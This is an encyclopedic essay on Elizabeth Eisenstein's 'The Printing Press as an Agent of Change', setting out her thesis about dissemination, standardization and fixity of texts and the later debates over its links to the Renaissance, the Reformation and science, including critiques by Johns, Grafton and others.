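# Elizabeth Eisenstein's The Printing Press as an Agent of Change and its thesis

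## The book, its question and its limits

*The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) is a two-volume history by the American historian Elizabeth L. Eisenstein (1923–2016). It examines how learning in Western Europe changed after printing shops replaced copyists in the later fifteenth century. Eisenstein argued that this shift changed the character of the Renaissance and helped cause the Reformation and modern science. She called it the "unacknowledged revolution" because she thought historians had barely studied its effects. The book won Phi Beta Kappa's Ralph Waldo Emerson Award, and scholars have argued over it ever since.

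Eisenstein was a newcomer to the subject. She had specialized in the French Revolution and early nineteenth-century France, and her first book, published in 1959, was a biography of the conspirator Filippo Michele Buonarroti. In 1963 she read "The Great Mutation", Carl Bridenbaugh's presidential address to the American Historical Association. Bridenbaugh warned that a "run-away technology" was cutting people off from their past, and he mourned the loss of a common culture of Bible reading. Eisenstein thought he had mistaken a symptom for a diagnosis. That culture was a by-product of an invention only five hundred years old, and many cultivated Catholics had never shared it. The historians she knew were struggling because more was coming out than anyone could put in order, not because they suffered from amnesia.

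Eisenstein was wondering whether to add to what had already been written when she came across *The Gutenberg Galaxy* (1962) by Marshall McLuhan, a Canadian professor of English. McLuhan declared the age of Gutenberg over and historical methods obsolete, and seemed to her to enjoy saying so. He made her more curious about what printing had done, and some of the changes he mentioned seemed useful for problems about early modern Europe that had long dissatisfied her. But she rejected his method. In *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought* (1968), she complained that he had deliberately jumbled his data and did not care about historical context. By 1979 she thought he had put her colleagues off the topic, since they tended to dismiss any interest in it as "McLuhanite".

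Eisenstein had expected to find a large literature on the consequences of printing. She found plenty on early printers, censorship and the book trade, but no book or even sizeable article that surveyed those consequences. The best general histories covered only production and sales. S. H. Steinberg, who wrote one of them, said that no political, religious or literary movement could be fully understood without considering the influence of the press, but he never explained what that influence was. Reviewers agreed that the gap was real. Richard Schlatter, a Rutgers professor who disliked much about the book, granted that no one had really asked its question before. He noted in *Two Books About Printing* that the 1940 edition of a standard encyclopedia of world history left out the invention of printing.

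### Books before print

Eisenstein thought the neglect arose partly because modern scholars can only see the earlier world "through a veil of print". They read a medieval text in a printed edition that gives a date, a title and a comparison of the surviving copies. Medieval readers often had one copy and none of this information. She used "scribal culture" for the conditions of learning when people copied every book by hand, and "print culture" for those that replaced them in Western Europe.

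In *The Printing Revolution in Early Modern Europe*, the later, shorter version of her work, Eisenstein describes how people copied books by hand. Monks worked in monastery writing rooms, or scriptoria, often from dictation, for the remission of sins. From the twelfth century, lay booksellers called stationers began to replace them in university towns. A stationer divided a text among several copyists, who worked in different places, and paid them by the piece. Friars, popes and preachers made their own arrangements. After about 1350 the pattern became less clear again, because some monastic scriptoria revived and paper allowed more literate men to copy for themselves. Some monks still copied after printing arrived. Johannes Trithemius, abbot of Sponheim, wrote a treatise, which he then had printed, urging his monks to continue because writing on parchment would last a thousand years and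 print on paper would not.

In her 1968 article, Eisenstein estimated that a hard-working copyist produced two books in a little under a year, while an early printed edition ran to between two hundred and a thousand copies. She later said that there are no figures for the total output of copyists in the last fifty years before print. She doubted that the question made sense, since there was no typical bookseller, scribe or manuscript to take an average from.

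Keeping a text was as hard as making one. Mistakes built up as copyists worked from one another's copies, and library collections tended to shrink over time. A scholar who found a lost Latin work in a remote monastery could not share it with the rest of learned Europe, or even let them know he had it, and some works found this way were lost again. Schlatter found this part of the argument the most persuasive. No library owned all of Cicero's surviving works, and no one knew how much had survived. Outside a few favoured centres, books were so scarce that even educated people relied heavily on listening and memory, and authors "published" by reading aloud. The uniform maps, chronologies and reference works that modern students take for granted did not exist.

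### Plan and claim

The 1979 book runs to nearly 800 pages in three parts. Part one has two chapters, in which Eisenstein sets out what changed in how books were made and handled. Part two has one long chapter on the Renaissance and another on the Reformation. Part three covers science, from the recovery of ancient texts to Copernicus and the trial of Galileo. Eisenstein had published earlier drafts of the first three chapters as articles between 1968 and 1971 to draw criticism from specialists. Most of the fourth chapter and everything after it were new.

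In her second chapter, *Defining the initial shift; some features of print culture*, Eisenstein lists the six features that the rest of the book depends on. Dissemination is the rise in the number of copies and in the number of different texts one reader could consult. Standardization means that copies within an edition were nearly identical, so distant readers could refer to the same page, figure or error. Reorganization is the new ordering of material by editors and printers, for example in indexes and catalogues. Data collection is the gathering of corrections and new information for successive editions. Preservation, which she also called typographical fixity, is print's ability to keep texts from being lost or altered. Amplification and reinforcement is the effect of repeating the same messages and stereotypes in book after book. Dissemination, standardization and preservation became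 the best known. She gave preservation special weight, and admitted some unease about fixing in print views on the subject that were still changing.

Eisenstein's clearest short statement of her thesis comes from a 1977 lecture at the Library of Congress, quoted in *Analytical Intellectual Biography of Elizabeth L. Eisenstein* (Williams, 2004). She said that printing gave the Renaissance in Italy a different character, and that it "ought to be considered among the causes" of the Reformation and of modern science. Her claim about the Renaissance is weaker than the other two because the Renaissance was under way before Gutenberg, so printing could only redirect it.

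Eisenstein wrote in her preface that the title refers to "an agent not to the agent", and she called it absurd to reduce the other developments of the age to a shift in communications. She wanted to explain "why many variables, long present, began to interact in new ways". She expected to be accused of technological determinism, the view that a technology by itself determines how a society changes, and conceded that a disclaimer in a preface means little unless the rest of the book supports it.

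Schlatter did not think it did. He first summed up the thesis as saying that printing caused all three movements, then corrected himself to say that it "assured the success" of them, and ended by calling printing her "uncaused cause". The last complaint has some basis in the book's design, since Eisenstein begins with presses already spreading from town to town. She left the question of what prepared the way for Gutenberg to others, who she said had already written a great deal about it. That was a sensible division of labour, but if a growing appetite for books helped bring about both the press and some of the later changes, a history that opens with the press will tend to give it too much credit.

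In the book, "printing press" is shorthand for movable metal type, oil-based ink and related techniques, and above all for the workshops that used them, which opened in many European towns over about two decades. Eisenstein would have liked to name the early printer as her agent of change, since she regarded certain master printers as the unsung heroes of the period, but she named the tool because it made cataloguing simpler. The choice matters for the charge of determinism because the title names a device, while she mainly meant workshops of people who had customers and rivals.

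Eisenstein wrote about a small group, the Latin-reading professional elites who already had books, and how they moved from one kind of literate culture to another. She gave the spread of literacy only marginal attention. She knew this was unfashionable when social historians were turning to the illiterate majority, but she argued that printing affected a Latin-reading professor differently from an artisan who could not read, and that leaving out the professor would lose a chance to explain the great intellectual changes. She also left politics for another book, stopped after roughly two centuries of printing, and drew mostly on French and English examples.

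Eisenstein set aside Asia, Eastern Europe, the Near East and the New World. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books of October 25, 1979 pointed out that this left out an obvious test, China. The Chinese printed books on a large scale from the tenth century and had movable type in the eleventh, but no scientific revolution followed. The reviewer suggested that movable type was neither quicker nor cheaper for a script of thousands of characters, whereas an alphabet has only a few dozen letters. If that is right, the Chinese case supports Eisenstein, but it also means that the effects of printing depend on the alphabet, a much older invention. She had not claimed otherwise, and applying her conclusions outside Western Europe requires evidence she did not provide.

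### The objection about sources

Eisenstein did little original research for the book. In the preface, she wrote that it is "based on monographic literature not archival research" and warned that she might blunder by trusting authorities who were "outdated or unsound". She was trained in archival research and had used it for her biography of Buonarroti, but the new subject was too wide for one person to cover from the documents.

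Schlatter objected harshly that Eisenstein freely corrected scholars who were better than she was, in a book that added almost nothing from original sources. He still judged it "very important", and considered combining hundreds of specialized studies a necessary part of historical work. The reviewer in the New York Review of Books was kinder, and thought secondary sources inevitable in a synthesis of this scope and valuable to specialists, who otherwise risk seeing no further than their own field. But the same reviewer wanted clearer signs that she had handled early printed books, and found "one disquieting little clue". Her discussion of the preface to Copernicus's great work gives the Latin for "to the reader" five times as *Ad Lectorum*, an elementary mistake for *Ad Lectorem*.

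The figures in Eisenstein's 1968 article show better than a misprint how her method can go wrong. She reckoned that it took ten copyists to supply one scholar with twenty books, while a single printer could supply twenty such scholars. She explained in a footnote that she had simplified numbers from two modern histories, one about printers in Venice and the other about copyists around Paris and Orléans. She called the contrast very rough. A printer could almost certainly supply more books than a copyist, but the ratio is too rough to quote as a measurement.

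Eisenstein first wrote that book production moved from scriptoria to printing shops. A specialist pointed out that in university towns it had left the scriptoria three centuries earlier. She accepted much of this criticism and used the word "scriptoria" more carefully, but insisted that university towns were not the whole of Europe.

Martin Lowry's study of the Venetian publisher Aldus Manutius, the other book in Schlatter's review, shows what archives can add. Lowry examined eleven manuscripts that had passed through the Aldine shop and still bore the printers' inky thumbprints. He found so many misprints and misreadings that Aldus, who was famous for exemplary editing, appeared slipshod. Eisenstein could not have learned this from the older secondary literature, but she at least knew where such work was going on, because Lowry had shared his with her before he published it. Her dependence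 on other people's research is therefore a good reason to check her particular statements, but a weaker objection to her question, which archival researchers had mostly not been asking.

### The short version

In 1983 Eisenstein abridged the work for general readers as *The Printing Revolution in Early Modern Europe*. The abridgment has about 300 pages, adds illustrations and drops the footnotes. By Williams's count, it replaces a 59-page bibliographical index with a 14-page reading list. In a 1978 review of the English translation of a French history of the book, Eisenstein had herself lamented that the publisher left out the bibliography.

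The 2005 second edition has footnotes again, though Eisenstein still sends readers to the full work for complete references. It also has a new afterword of about 45 pages, "Revisiting the Printing Revolution", in which she responds to a quarter-century of controversy and again argues that the coming of print was a communications revolution. In 2002 she said the most common complaint was that she had exaggerated how revolutionary the change was and played down how gradual it was. That year she also debated the historian Adrian Johns, who argued that the reliability of print came from how people used it, not from the press itself.

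The tables of contents show where the cuts are. Page sizes differ and the short version has dozens of pictures, so the page counts are only a rough guide.

| Subject | Pages in 1979 | Pages in the short version (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| The shift to print and its features | about 160 | 120 |
| The Renaissance | 140 | 41 |
| The Reformation | about 150 | 45 |
| Science | 230 | 77 |

Readers of only the abridged version get most of what Eisenstein said about print in general, but less than a third of the history she used to support it. In the introduction, she still warns that printing was one agent among several. She no longer admits that the work rests on other scholars' monographs, and instead asks readers to treat the book as "an extended essay". She also drops her explanation that "printing press" is a label for a whole group of changes. The title is also stronger, with "revolution" replacing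 "agent of change".

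## What printing did to texts: more copies, matching copies, lasting copies

Before printing, a copyist made every book from scratch, so the hundredth copy took as long as the first and differed from it in small ways. In a printing shop, a compositor set each page in metal type once, and the press crew printed as many sheets from it as the publisher wanted. Eisenstein derived dissemination, standardization and fixity from this change, first in her 1968 article and then at greater length in the book. Hardly anyone disputes that printing multiplied copies, but historians have argued more about how well the copies matched, and most of all about fixity.

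### More copies

Eisenstein put a copyist's output at about two books a year, so an edition of 500 copies would have taken one copyist some 250 years. This overstates the advantage of the press, because it compares one person with a whole shop. Output per worker is a fairer measure, and it can be estimated for Aldus Manutius's shop in Venice. Drawing on Martin Lowry's study of Aldus, the French historian Chartier (1981) estimated in *L'ancien régime typographique* that a shop of about fifteen workers produced at least 120,000 books in twenty years. This comes to about 400 books a year for each worker, or 200 times the copyist's rate. The figure leaves out the people who made the paper and the type, and some of Aldus's books were pocket-sized, but the gap would still be huge even after a large correction.

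The 1979 book makes a more striking comparison, between the prices of printing and copying. The Ripoli press in Florence charged three florins a gathering to set and print Marsilio Ficino's Latin translation of Plato, and a scribe might have charged one florin to copy the same gathering. For three times the scribe's fee, the press produced 1,025 copies instead of one, so its charge per copy was about 1/340 of the scribe's. According to *The First Edition of Plato's Opera*, the press signed the contract in January 1484, two backers put up the money, and the printers had finished four of the five parts by the end of September.

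The three florins covered only typesetting and presswork, so no reader got Plato for a 340th of the old price. The University of Glasgow's catalogue entry, *Plato*, lists 562 leaves in a format with two leaves to a sheet, so the whole edition needed about 288,000 sheets of paper. Typesetting costs the same for one copy or a thousand, but every extra copy needs more paper. Booksellers mostly sold unbound sheets, as *Costs We Don't Think About* explains, and the buyer paid extra for binding and for any hand-painted initials and decoration. Printers also had to find buyers for the books they had made, whereas scribes often worked to order. One Augsburg firm printed 36,000 books when the town had half that many inhabitants. Printed books did cost less than manuscripts, according to the Dutch book-history site Bibliopolis, but large ones remained expensive.

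Eisenstein was more interested in what happened when a reader could own many different books than in extra copies of one book. She found the word "dissemination" distracting because it suggests scattering, while printing brought scattered texts together for the individual reader. A scholar no longer had to travel from library to library to consult them. In the age of scribes he might have spent his career writing commentary on a single text, but with several on the shelf he could see where they disagreed and combine their ideas. The historians Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin had observed that early printers reproduced old works faster than new ones, and concluded that printing did not speed up the adoption of new theories. Eisenstein responded by asking where the new theories had come from, and suggested that a larger supply of old texts had helped to produce them.

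Early printers, for example, issued maps based on the second-century geographer Ptolemy along with twelfth-century maps of the world. Sailors had better hand-drawn charts, but few people had ever seen them. The printed maps reached many more readers, who could now compare different pictures of the earth and had a reason to resolve the contradictions.

The same process also multiplied nonsense. Craftsmen had kept their recipes within closed circles, where alchemy and magic mixed with metalwork and medicine. When printers published this material, few readers could tell which parts were sound. Ficino also translated a collection of mystical writings attributed to an ancient Egyptian sage, Hermes Trismegistus. Printers published fifteen editions by 1500 and many more in the next century before a scholar showed that the collection dated from the third century AD. They also printed hieroglyphs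 more than three hundred years before scholars deciphered them. Other readers filled their shelves with catechisms and devotional works and did not compare texts. Eisenstein concluded that printing brought "new forms of mystification" as well as enlightenment.

The idea that printing encouraged both scholarship and superstition, and both piety and worldliness, is more realistic than the idea that it simply spread knowledge. But it is harder to test, because almost anything that happened in the sixteenth century would fit it.

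Anthony Grafton, a historian of Renaissance scholarship, raised an empirical objection. In a 1980 review, summarized in Whiki's reading notes *Grafton 1980*, he pointed out that scholars could build large and varied libraries before print. If so, the comparison of texts did not begin with printing, though printing may have allowed many more people to do it. These additional readers did not necessarily come from new social groups. Aldus's pocket editions of the Latin classics often cost more than other publishers' large ones, and Chartier notes that they suited travelling diplomats and other educated men in the service of princes. This fits Eisenstein's focus on people who already had books better than it fits the popular picture of cheap print opening learning to everyone.

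### Matching copies

A manuscript that reached a printing shop became "copy", which someone had to mark up for the compositor. Eisenstein thought this changed how people looked at texts. A scribe had to concentrate on shaping even, handsome letters, while an editor preparing copy had to think about the contents, such as where the sections began and how a reader would find anything. Printers competed for buyers, so an improvement that helped sell one edition soon appeared in others.

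In two manuscripts of the same work, a passage usually falls on different leaves, so a reference to a leaf is useful only to someone with the same manuscript. In a printed edition, the passage is on the same page in every copy, so scholars in different countries can refer to it by page number in their letters. In 1516 the Basel printer Johann Froben put Arabic numerals on every page of Erasmus's New Testament, and he was the first to do so with Scripture. Numbered pages made indexes and cross-references more accurate, and title pages made books easier to catalogue and date.

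Eisenstein's best argument that printing standardized texts is about mistakes. Early printers made many, and reproduced them in many copies. In 1631 the printers of an English Bible left the word "not" out of the commandment against adultery, and the authorities fined them for what became known as the "wicked Bible". No scribe could have made an error on that scale. But a printer could also publish a list of errata that told every owner of the edition which word to change on which page. Erasmus could do this, but St Jerome could not because the mistakes in his works differed from one manuscript to the next. A long list of errata is therefore evidence that the copies were alike, as well as that the text was faulty.

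Eisenstein cared more about maps, diagrams, tables and mathematical notation than about corrected wording. A printer could reproduce a woodcut exactly, and a reader far away could check it against the sky or a dissected body. She called these images "exactly repeatable pictorial statements," a phrase from William Ivins's study of prints, although she thought he underrated type.

The copies did not match perfectly. Printers sometimes corrected a page partway through the run or reset part of a book, and Eisenstein acknowledged that variants multiplied. The 1484 Plato has errata after the text, according to CRL's library record *Prohemium Marsilii ficini florētini in libros Platonis ad Laurentium medicem Virum Magnanimum*, so its printers expected readers' copies to agree. But University of Glasgow cataloguers note that one gathering of six leaves exists in more than one setting of type. Such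 differences weaken the claim that copies matched only a little, because errata and page references work as long as copies are nearly the same.

A better objection is that many of the reader's aids predated printing. Chartier observes that copyists in monasteries and universities had invented indexes, concordances and catalogues well before Gutenberg, and that Eisenstein acknowledged this. Her claim has to be that printing made such aids more precise and much more common. It also has to allow that matching copies may all reproduce a badly edited text, as Lowry found when he examined Aldus's editing.

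### Lasting copies

While copyists' mistakes built up in the texts, books were also disappearing. Readers wore them out, thieves stole them, and damp, vermin and fire destroyed them in storage. A great library could delay the loss, but if it burned or was broken up, many works were lost at once.

Printed texts survive because there are so many copies. About 100 of the 1,025 copies of the 1484 Plato still exist, according to *The First Edition of Plato's Opera*, enough that the text is in no danger. Printing also made it easier to improve a text over time, because a printer who reissued a work could start from the last edition and fix what readers had complained about. "Fixity" is a slightly misleading name for this, since much of its value to Eisenstein was that a text stayed the same long enough for people to correct it.

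Eisenstein called preservation "possibly the most important" of the new features because the others depended on it for their long-term effect. More copies and better reference books would have helped one generation of scholars, but if those books had then decayed, the next would have had to start again. For the same reason, she considered slow progress in astronomy normal during the age of scribes, and instead sought to explain how scholars at the Alexandrian Museum had held off the loss of texts long enough to make any progress at all.

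She applied the idea to languages too. Western Europe did not lose its knowledge of Greek again after printers cut Greek type, even though the Ottomans had conquered the Greek-speaking lands. Small languages with a primer, catechism or Bible printed in the sixteenth century tended to keep their own literature, while others survived only as spoken dialects. She took this second point from the printing historian S. H. Steinberg and conceded that other causes may have been involved in cases he did not cite.

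One of Eisenstein's examples is Magna Carta, the charter that King John granted in 1215, which officials were supposed to proclaim twice a year in every English shire. By 1237 people were already confused about which charter was meant. In 1533 anyone who opened the printed "Great Boke of Statutes" could see from a table at the front how often later kings had confirmed the charter. She inferred that once subjects could look up the precedents, rulers found it harder to claim they were following immemorial custom, and that people fought harder over precedents because they were harder to erase.

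The Magna Carta example is imperfect. Part of the confusion in 1237 must have come from the Crown, which had issued several versions of the charter, and better copying would not have prevented it. Printing also did not give the charter a settled text. According to Trigg's *Magna Carta in Print and in English Translation*, a London printer first published it in Latin in 1508, and the first complete English translation followed in 1534 with two pages of errata. A corrected version appeared in about 1541. In 1556 the printer Richard Tottel offered law students another edition, saying that even the best earlier ones were full of faults. Trigg concludes that printers had a commercial interest in leaving the text unfixed, because they needed reasons to sell it again.

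Trigg is surely right about the motive, but Tottel's sales pitch also supports Eisenstein. He said he had corrected his predecessors' mistakes, numbered the chapters properly and added an alphabetical table, which is the gradual improvement from edition to edition that she described. He had also checked the text against the rolls of Parliament, so in 1556 the printed book still relied on a handwritten record for its authority.

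### The dispute over fixity

According to Whiki's notes on Grafton's review, he thought Eisenstein "minimizes the extent to which any text could circulate in stable form" before print.

He added, following the scholar Paul Oskar Kristeller, that a fifteenth-century author published in the same way whether his book went to a scribe or a printer. The author prepared a fair copy, and the book counted as published on the day he let others reproduce it. Scribal publication was evidently more orderly than Eisenstein allowed. But starting from a good fair copy did not prevent damage to the text a century later, when people were making copies of copies, and she thought the worst damage occurred at that stage.

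Adrian Johns, a historian of science, made a more radical objection in *The Nature of the Book* (1998). He argued, in a passage Williams quotes, that the power to preserve texts belongs to "printing put to use in particular ways". Seventeenth-century readers could not tell from a printed page whether the author had approved it or the printer had set it honestly, so they had to judge the people who made and sold the book. Piracy was common, and Times Higher Education's *Printing practice done by the book* notes that the term covered practices ranging from unauthorized reprinting to abridgement, translation and plagiarism. In London, the Stationers' Company, the guild of printers and booksellers, kept a register of who could print which title and searched the premises of suspected offenders. On Johns's account, people slowly made print trustworthy through such rules and policing.

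Johns took one of his main cases, the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, from Eisenstein's book. She had used Tycho to show what fixity did for science, and Johns looked at the trouble Tycho took to get it. The Austin Chronicle's *The Nature of the Book* recounts that Tycho printed his observations on a press at his castle-observatory and had them delivered by hand to noblemen and universities, so that he controlled the writing, printing and distribution. He would hardly have needed to do this if a press guaranteed faithful copies. Johns found Eisenstein's account "oddly disconnected" from experiences like this. The case shows that authors could not take fixity for granted, but also that Tycho, who had the money to employ scribes, still thought a press worth having.

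Johns's method makes it hard to judge how typical such troubles were. In a passage in Whiki's *Johns 1998*, he proposes to study print by looking for moments when people disputed its basic principles. This is a good way to learn how conventions arose, but it will turn up more unreliable books than an ordinary sample would. According to a review in Kirkus Reviews, he does concede that printed books stabilized texts to some degree.

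Eisenstein and Johns debated each other in the *American Historical Review* in 2002, and both gave some ground. In *An Unacknowledged Revolution Revisited*, as quoted by Williams, Eisenstein (2002) called Johns's work impressive in many respects and said they agreed more than some reviewers had suggested. But she accused him of jumping over hundreds of years and confusing the spread of printing shops in the fifteenth century with the industrialization of printing four centuries later. In *How to Acknowledge a Revolution*, Johns (2002) accepted that the beginning of print culture was among the most important episodes in Western history, and said he meant to supplement her book, not replace it. He still thought her approach had faults she could not easily fix from within, and that it had trouble accommodating newer research on how people read.

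Peter Stallybrass, a scholar of early modern literature, later defended Eisenstein's conclusion while giving up much of her evidence. He acknowledged that most specialists thought Johns had discredited her thesis, but argued that the case for a printing revolution was even stronger than she had made it. He thought both sides had focused too much on books, since many printed sheets never became part of one. Gutenberg interrupted work on his Bible to print 2,000 indulgences, church certificates remitting punishment for sin, with blanks for the buyer's name and the date. In 1499–1500 one printer made 142,950 of them for the monastery of Montserrat. Governments adopted printed forms for taxes. Stallybrass concluded that the most radical effect of printing was to make people write by hand, since these forms had blanks to fill in.

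Johns's objections have less force here, since a tax form gets its authority from the government and depends little on whether the bookseller is trustworthy. But Stallybrass was defending a different revolution from Eisenstein's. It reached taxpayers and churchgoers as well as scholars who read Latin, and it worked more through administration than learning. Eisenstein had already written in 1968 that Gutenberg's indulgences and calendars deserved at least as much attention as his Bibles, but she did not build her main argument on them.

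Some of these disagreements are about fact. Historians can compare manuscripts of the same work to see how much the text changed in copying, count the variants within printed editions, and find out how often and how badly pirates reprinted books. If ordinary manuscripts turn out to have varied less than Eisenstein supposed, or ordinary printed books more, then printing did less to fix texts than she claimed.

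Eisenstein and Johns disagreed mostly about what counts as a cause. They could agree on every event in Tycho's career and still disagree, because she wanted to know what presses made possible and he wanted to know what people had to do before anyone benefited. Eisenstein pointed out that fourteenth-century copyists worked under supervision and still could not produce identical texts, so rules alone were not enough. Pirates had presses and produced matching copies, but readers had good reason to distrust them, so reliable print needed rules as well as presses. Eisenstein used "printing press" to include the workshops and the people who ran them, so her definition already had room for some of what Johns wanted to add, though she said much less than he did about how those people earned their readers' trust.

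## From printed texts to the Renaissance, the Reformation and modern science

Eisenstein argued that printing helped cause the Reformation and modern science, but claimed only that it changed the character of the Renaissance. In each case she had to show more than coinciding dates. *A classical revival reoriented* (1980), the Renaissance chapter of the full work, begins by quoting a professor of library science who admitted in 1940 that he could see no connection between printing and the cultural changes of the fifteenth century "except that they happened in the same period".

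### A revival that lasted

Medieval scholars had revived ancient learning several times, and each time much of it was lost again. The art historian Erwin Panofsky held that the Renaissance differed because its recovery of antiquity was total and permanent. Eisenstein agreed, but she credited printers with making it so, rather than the humanists who found the texts. When copyists produced more of one kind of text, they generally produced less of another, and a revival in one region often meant a shortage elsewhere. The humanists were recovering ancient works that university copyists had neglected, and later copyists could have neglected them again.

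Her example is the Roman poet Lucretius, whose *De rerum natura* explains the world by the motion of atoms. The humanist Poggio Bracciolini found a manuscript of the poem in 1417. That manuscript has since disappeared, and Eisenstein thought the future of the copy made from it was uncertain until a printed edition came out in 1473. Thirty more editions followed before 1600. She believed these editions permanently secured a school of philosophy that had come and gone for centuries.

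Lucretius's poem was probably at less risk of being lost than Eisenstein thought. Two ninth-century manuscripts survive in Leiden, and about fifty copies made by Italian scribes in the fifteenth century also survive. But even at 200 copies an edition, the low end of Eisenstein's range, printers would have produced more than 6,000 copies by 1600. The poem is therefore better evidence that printing spread texts than that it saved them from being lost.

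Greek is a stronger example. Jacob Burckhardt, the nineteenth-century historian who shaped the modern idea of the Renaissance, called it a "singular piece of good fortune" that Erasmus and other northerners had learned Greek before the last colony of Byzantine exiles in Italy died out in the 1520s. Eisenstein thought luck mattered little, because Aldus Manutius and others had already printed Greek texts, and the northerners on Burckhardt's list were printers or close allies of printers. A student with a printed grammar and printed editions of Greek authors depended much less on finding a Byzantine teacher.

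She added that permanence had a drawback. By the time scholars recovered further ancient works from papyri and from parchment that scribes had scraped and reused, print had fixed the classical curriculum, and these works have seemed peripheral ever since.

Eisenstein also tried to explain the famous individuality of the period. She suggested that medieval craftsmen had been just as distinctive but that nobody had preserved the stories about them. Leon Battista Alberti was probably not the first architect who was also an athlete, orator and scholar, but he was the first whose after-dinner speeches and boyhood boasts survived along with his buildings. She credited the press with their survival. The example does not work, because the life of Alberti that Burckhardt used survived in manuscript and first appeared in print in the eighteenth century.

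### Luther and the printers

The Catholic Church took up printing long before its opponents did. According to *Western Christendom Disrupted* (2013), the Reformation chapter in the online edition of Eisenstein's shorter book, churchmen enlisted printers in the crusade against the Turks and called the invention a gift from God. The first known item printed in England was an indulgence that William Caxton produced for an abbot in 1476. Printers had thus already helped to enlarge the indulgence trade when Martin Luther attacked it in his Ninety-Five Theses of 1517. Protestants soon claimed the invention for themselves. The University of Oregon's *Was there a media revolution in fifteenth-century Europe?* quotes the historian Johann Sleidan, who took printing as proof that God had chosen the Germans for a special mission.

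Eisenstein opens her chapter on the Reformation with an estimate by the English historian A. G. Dickens that Luther's thirty publications sold well over 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520. Dickens contrasted Luther with earlier heretics, the Waldensians and the followers of John Wyclif, who had no press. He thought a revolution on this scale could hardly have succeeded without one. Eisenstein goes a little further and writes that the press in large part started the Reformation.

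Dickens's figure comes to about 10,000 copies of each work. According to figures in *Rethinking "Distance From"* (Zhao, 2023), an average pamphlet edition ran to 1,250 copies or more, so each work would have needed up to eight editions. Dickens wrote that print let Luther make "exact, standardized" impressions on the European mind, but copies from eight editions would have matched less closely than copies from one. The number of reprints fits better with Eisenstein's emphasis on rival workshops looking for something to sell.

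Zhao also shows how fast the printers worked. By the end of 1517, Luther's writings had appeared in five towns, from Wittenberg to Basel, and by January 1518 papal theologians in Rome were examining his theses. Printers in 63 cities had published his work by 1530. In a sample of 904 editions of his pamphlets, 86.5 per cent were in German and almost half came from presses more than 400 kilometres from Wittenberg. Pamphlets printed both inside and outside that radius usually appeared in both areas within the same year.

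Copyists could not have matched this. But some historians, including Robert Scribner, have argued that most people heard the new ideas in sermons, in conversation or from pamphlets read aloud. If so, much of print's influence was indirect and came through the preachers and readers it supplied with texts. That is still a large role, and it fits Eisenstein's book, which is about people who could already read.

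### Why the split lasted

Eisenstein also wanted to explain why Christians did not reconcile after the Reformation. Earlier generations had set religious boundaries, removed them and set them again. She argued that a boundary became much harder to remove once thousands of people owned a printed creed or condemnation.

Bibles in the spoken languages deepened the division. Protestants gave up church Latin, and phrases from the translated Bible became far more common in their literature than in that of Catholic countries. Protestant writers could also combine the history of their church with that of their kings, as John Foxe did for England in his *Book of Martyrs*.

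Rulers gained from printing too. Clerics had overseen the copying of service books, but kings could now grant that business to lay printers under royal authority, and Catholic kings did so too. Christopher Plantin's firm in Antwerp worked under Philip II of Spain, and so avoided paying the Manutius firm, which held Rome's concession for breviaries. Although Plantin printed Catholic service books, he secretly belonged to the Family of Love, a sect that regarded doctrines and ceremonies as matters of indifference, as the New York Review of Books noted in 1979.

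The claim that print made religious divisions permanent is the weakest part of Eisenstein's account of the Reformation. The Greek and Latin churches had been divided since the eleventh century, long before printing reached Europe. In Bohemia the Hussites, followers of the reformer Jan Hus, won concessions from the Catholic Church in the 1430s and kept their own church for almost two centuries. The Habsburgs restored Catholicism there by force after 1620, even though Czech Protestants had a printed Bible. Print may have made such divisions harder to undo, but armies and princes mattered at least as much.

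### Did towns with presses turn Protestant?

Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, tested the connection between printing and the Reformation statistically. Simply comparing towns with and without presses would mislead, because printers settled where they expected to find readers and money, and such towns might have turned Protestant anyway. Rubin therefore used each town's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg had worked, as an instrumental variable. Printing spread outward from Mainz, so distance helps predict which towns had a press by 1500. If distance affected a town's religion only through printing, Rubin could estimate the effect of the press from the differences in printing that distance predicts.

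By this method, towns with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600 than otherwise similar towns without one. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In a draft, Rubin (2012) put it at 52.1 points, and an earlier draft, *Printing and Protestants* (2011), found a weaker effect across Western Europe than in the Holy Roman Empire.

Zhao doubts the method because neighbouring towns tend to resemble one another, so distance from almost any point on the map can seem to predict how an idea or technology spread. In simulations, distance from a chosen place often gave statistically significant results even when the true spread had several centres or none. In replications with real data, Zhao replaced Wittenberg, which other economists had used to predict Protestantism, with different cities and got similar results. Zhao extends the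 objection to Mainz mainly by argument, so Rubin's finding still stands, but with less support than the design seemed to give it.

Rubin's question is also narrower than Eisenstein's. Merchants carried pamphlets from town to town, so people without a local press could still read Luther. Comparing towns can show what effect a local press had, but not whether the Reformation would have happened in a Europe without printing. Many German towns also had little say over their religion, because from 1555 princes could decide the religion of their territories.

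Dittmar and Seabold came closer to Eisenstein's argument by studying competition between printers. They collected data on printing in every European city that had a press between 1454 and 1600. Competition predicted what printers published, and cities with more Protestant printing were more likely to change their institutions. To test whether competition had a causal effect, they used the deaths of printers, which altered competition for reasons unrelated to local religious opinion. Their findings support Eisenstein's view that the workshops mattered more than the press itself.

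There is also evidence for Schlatter's complaint that Eisenstein treated printing as an uncaused cause. Although the press influenced the adoption of Protestantism in Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini's *A time to print, a time to reform* too, they found that towns that had adopted mechanical clocks early were 34 to 40 percentage points more likely to have a press by 1500.

### Old astronomy and new

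Eisenstein knew science looked like a poor case for her thesis. In *The Book of Nature Transformed* (2013), the science chapter of the shorter book, she concedes that quacks made more use of print than professional scientists, who wrote in Latin and often kept their work from the press. Important treatises rarely sold well. Some historians thought early printers had held science back by reprinting so much obsolete material.

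Eisenstein saw the reprinting as a necessary first stage. Scholars had to recover what the astronomers of ancient Alexandria had known, and compare the versions, before they could go beyond it. The historian Thomas Kuhn had written that astronomers received no potentially revolutionary new data until half a century after the death of Nicolaus Copernicus, who put the sun at the centre of the planetary system. Eisenstein replied that the supply of old data had been transformed during Copernicus's lifetime (1473–1543). He did own printed astronomical tables, and he learned much of what he knew of Ptolemy from a summary printed in Venice in 1496.

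Other fields went through the same stages within a few decades. Conrad Gesner listed 12,000 Latin, Greek and Hebrew works in a bibliography of 1545, Abraham Ortelius published his atlas in 1570, and Joseph Scaliger reworked the basis of ancient chronology in 1583. Eisenstein observed that each of these fields first reproduced the achievements of Alexandria and then quickly surpassed them. The parallel suggests a common cause, since one specific to astronomy would not explain progress in bibliography.

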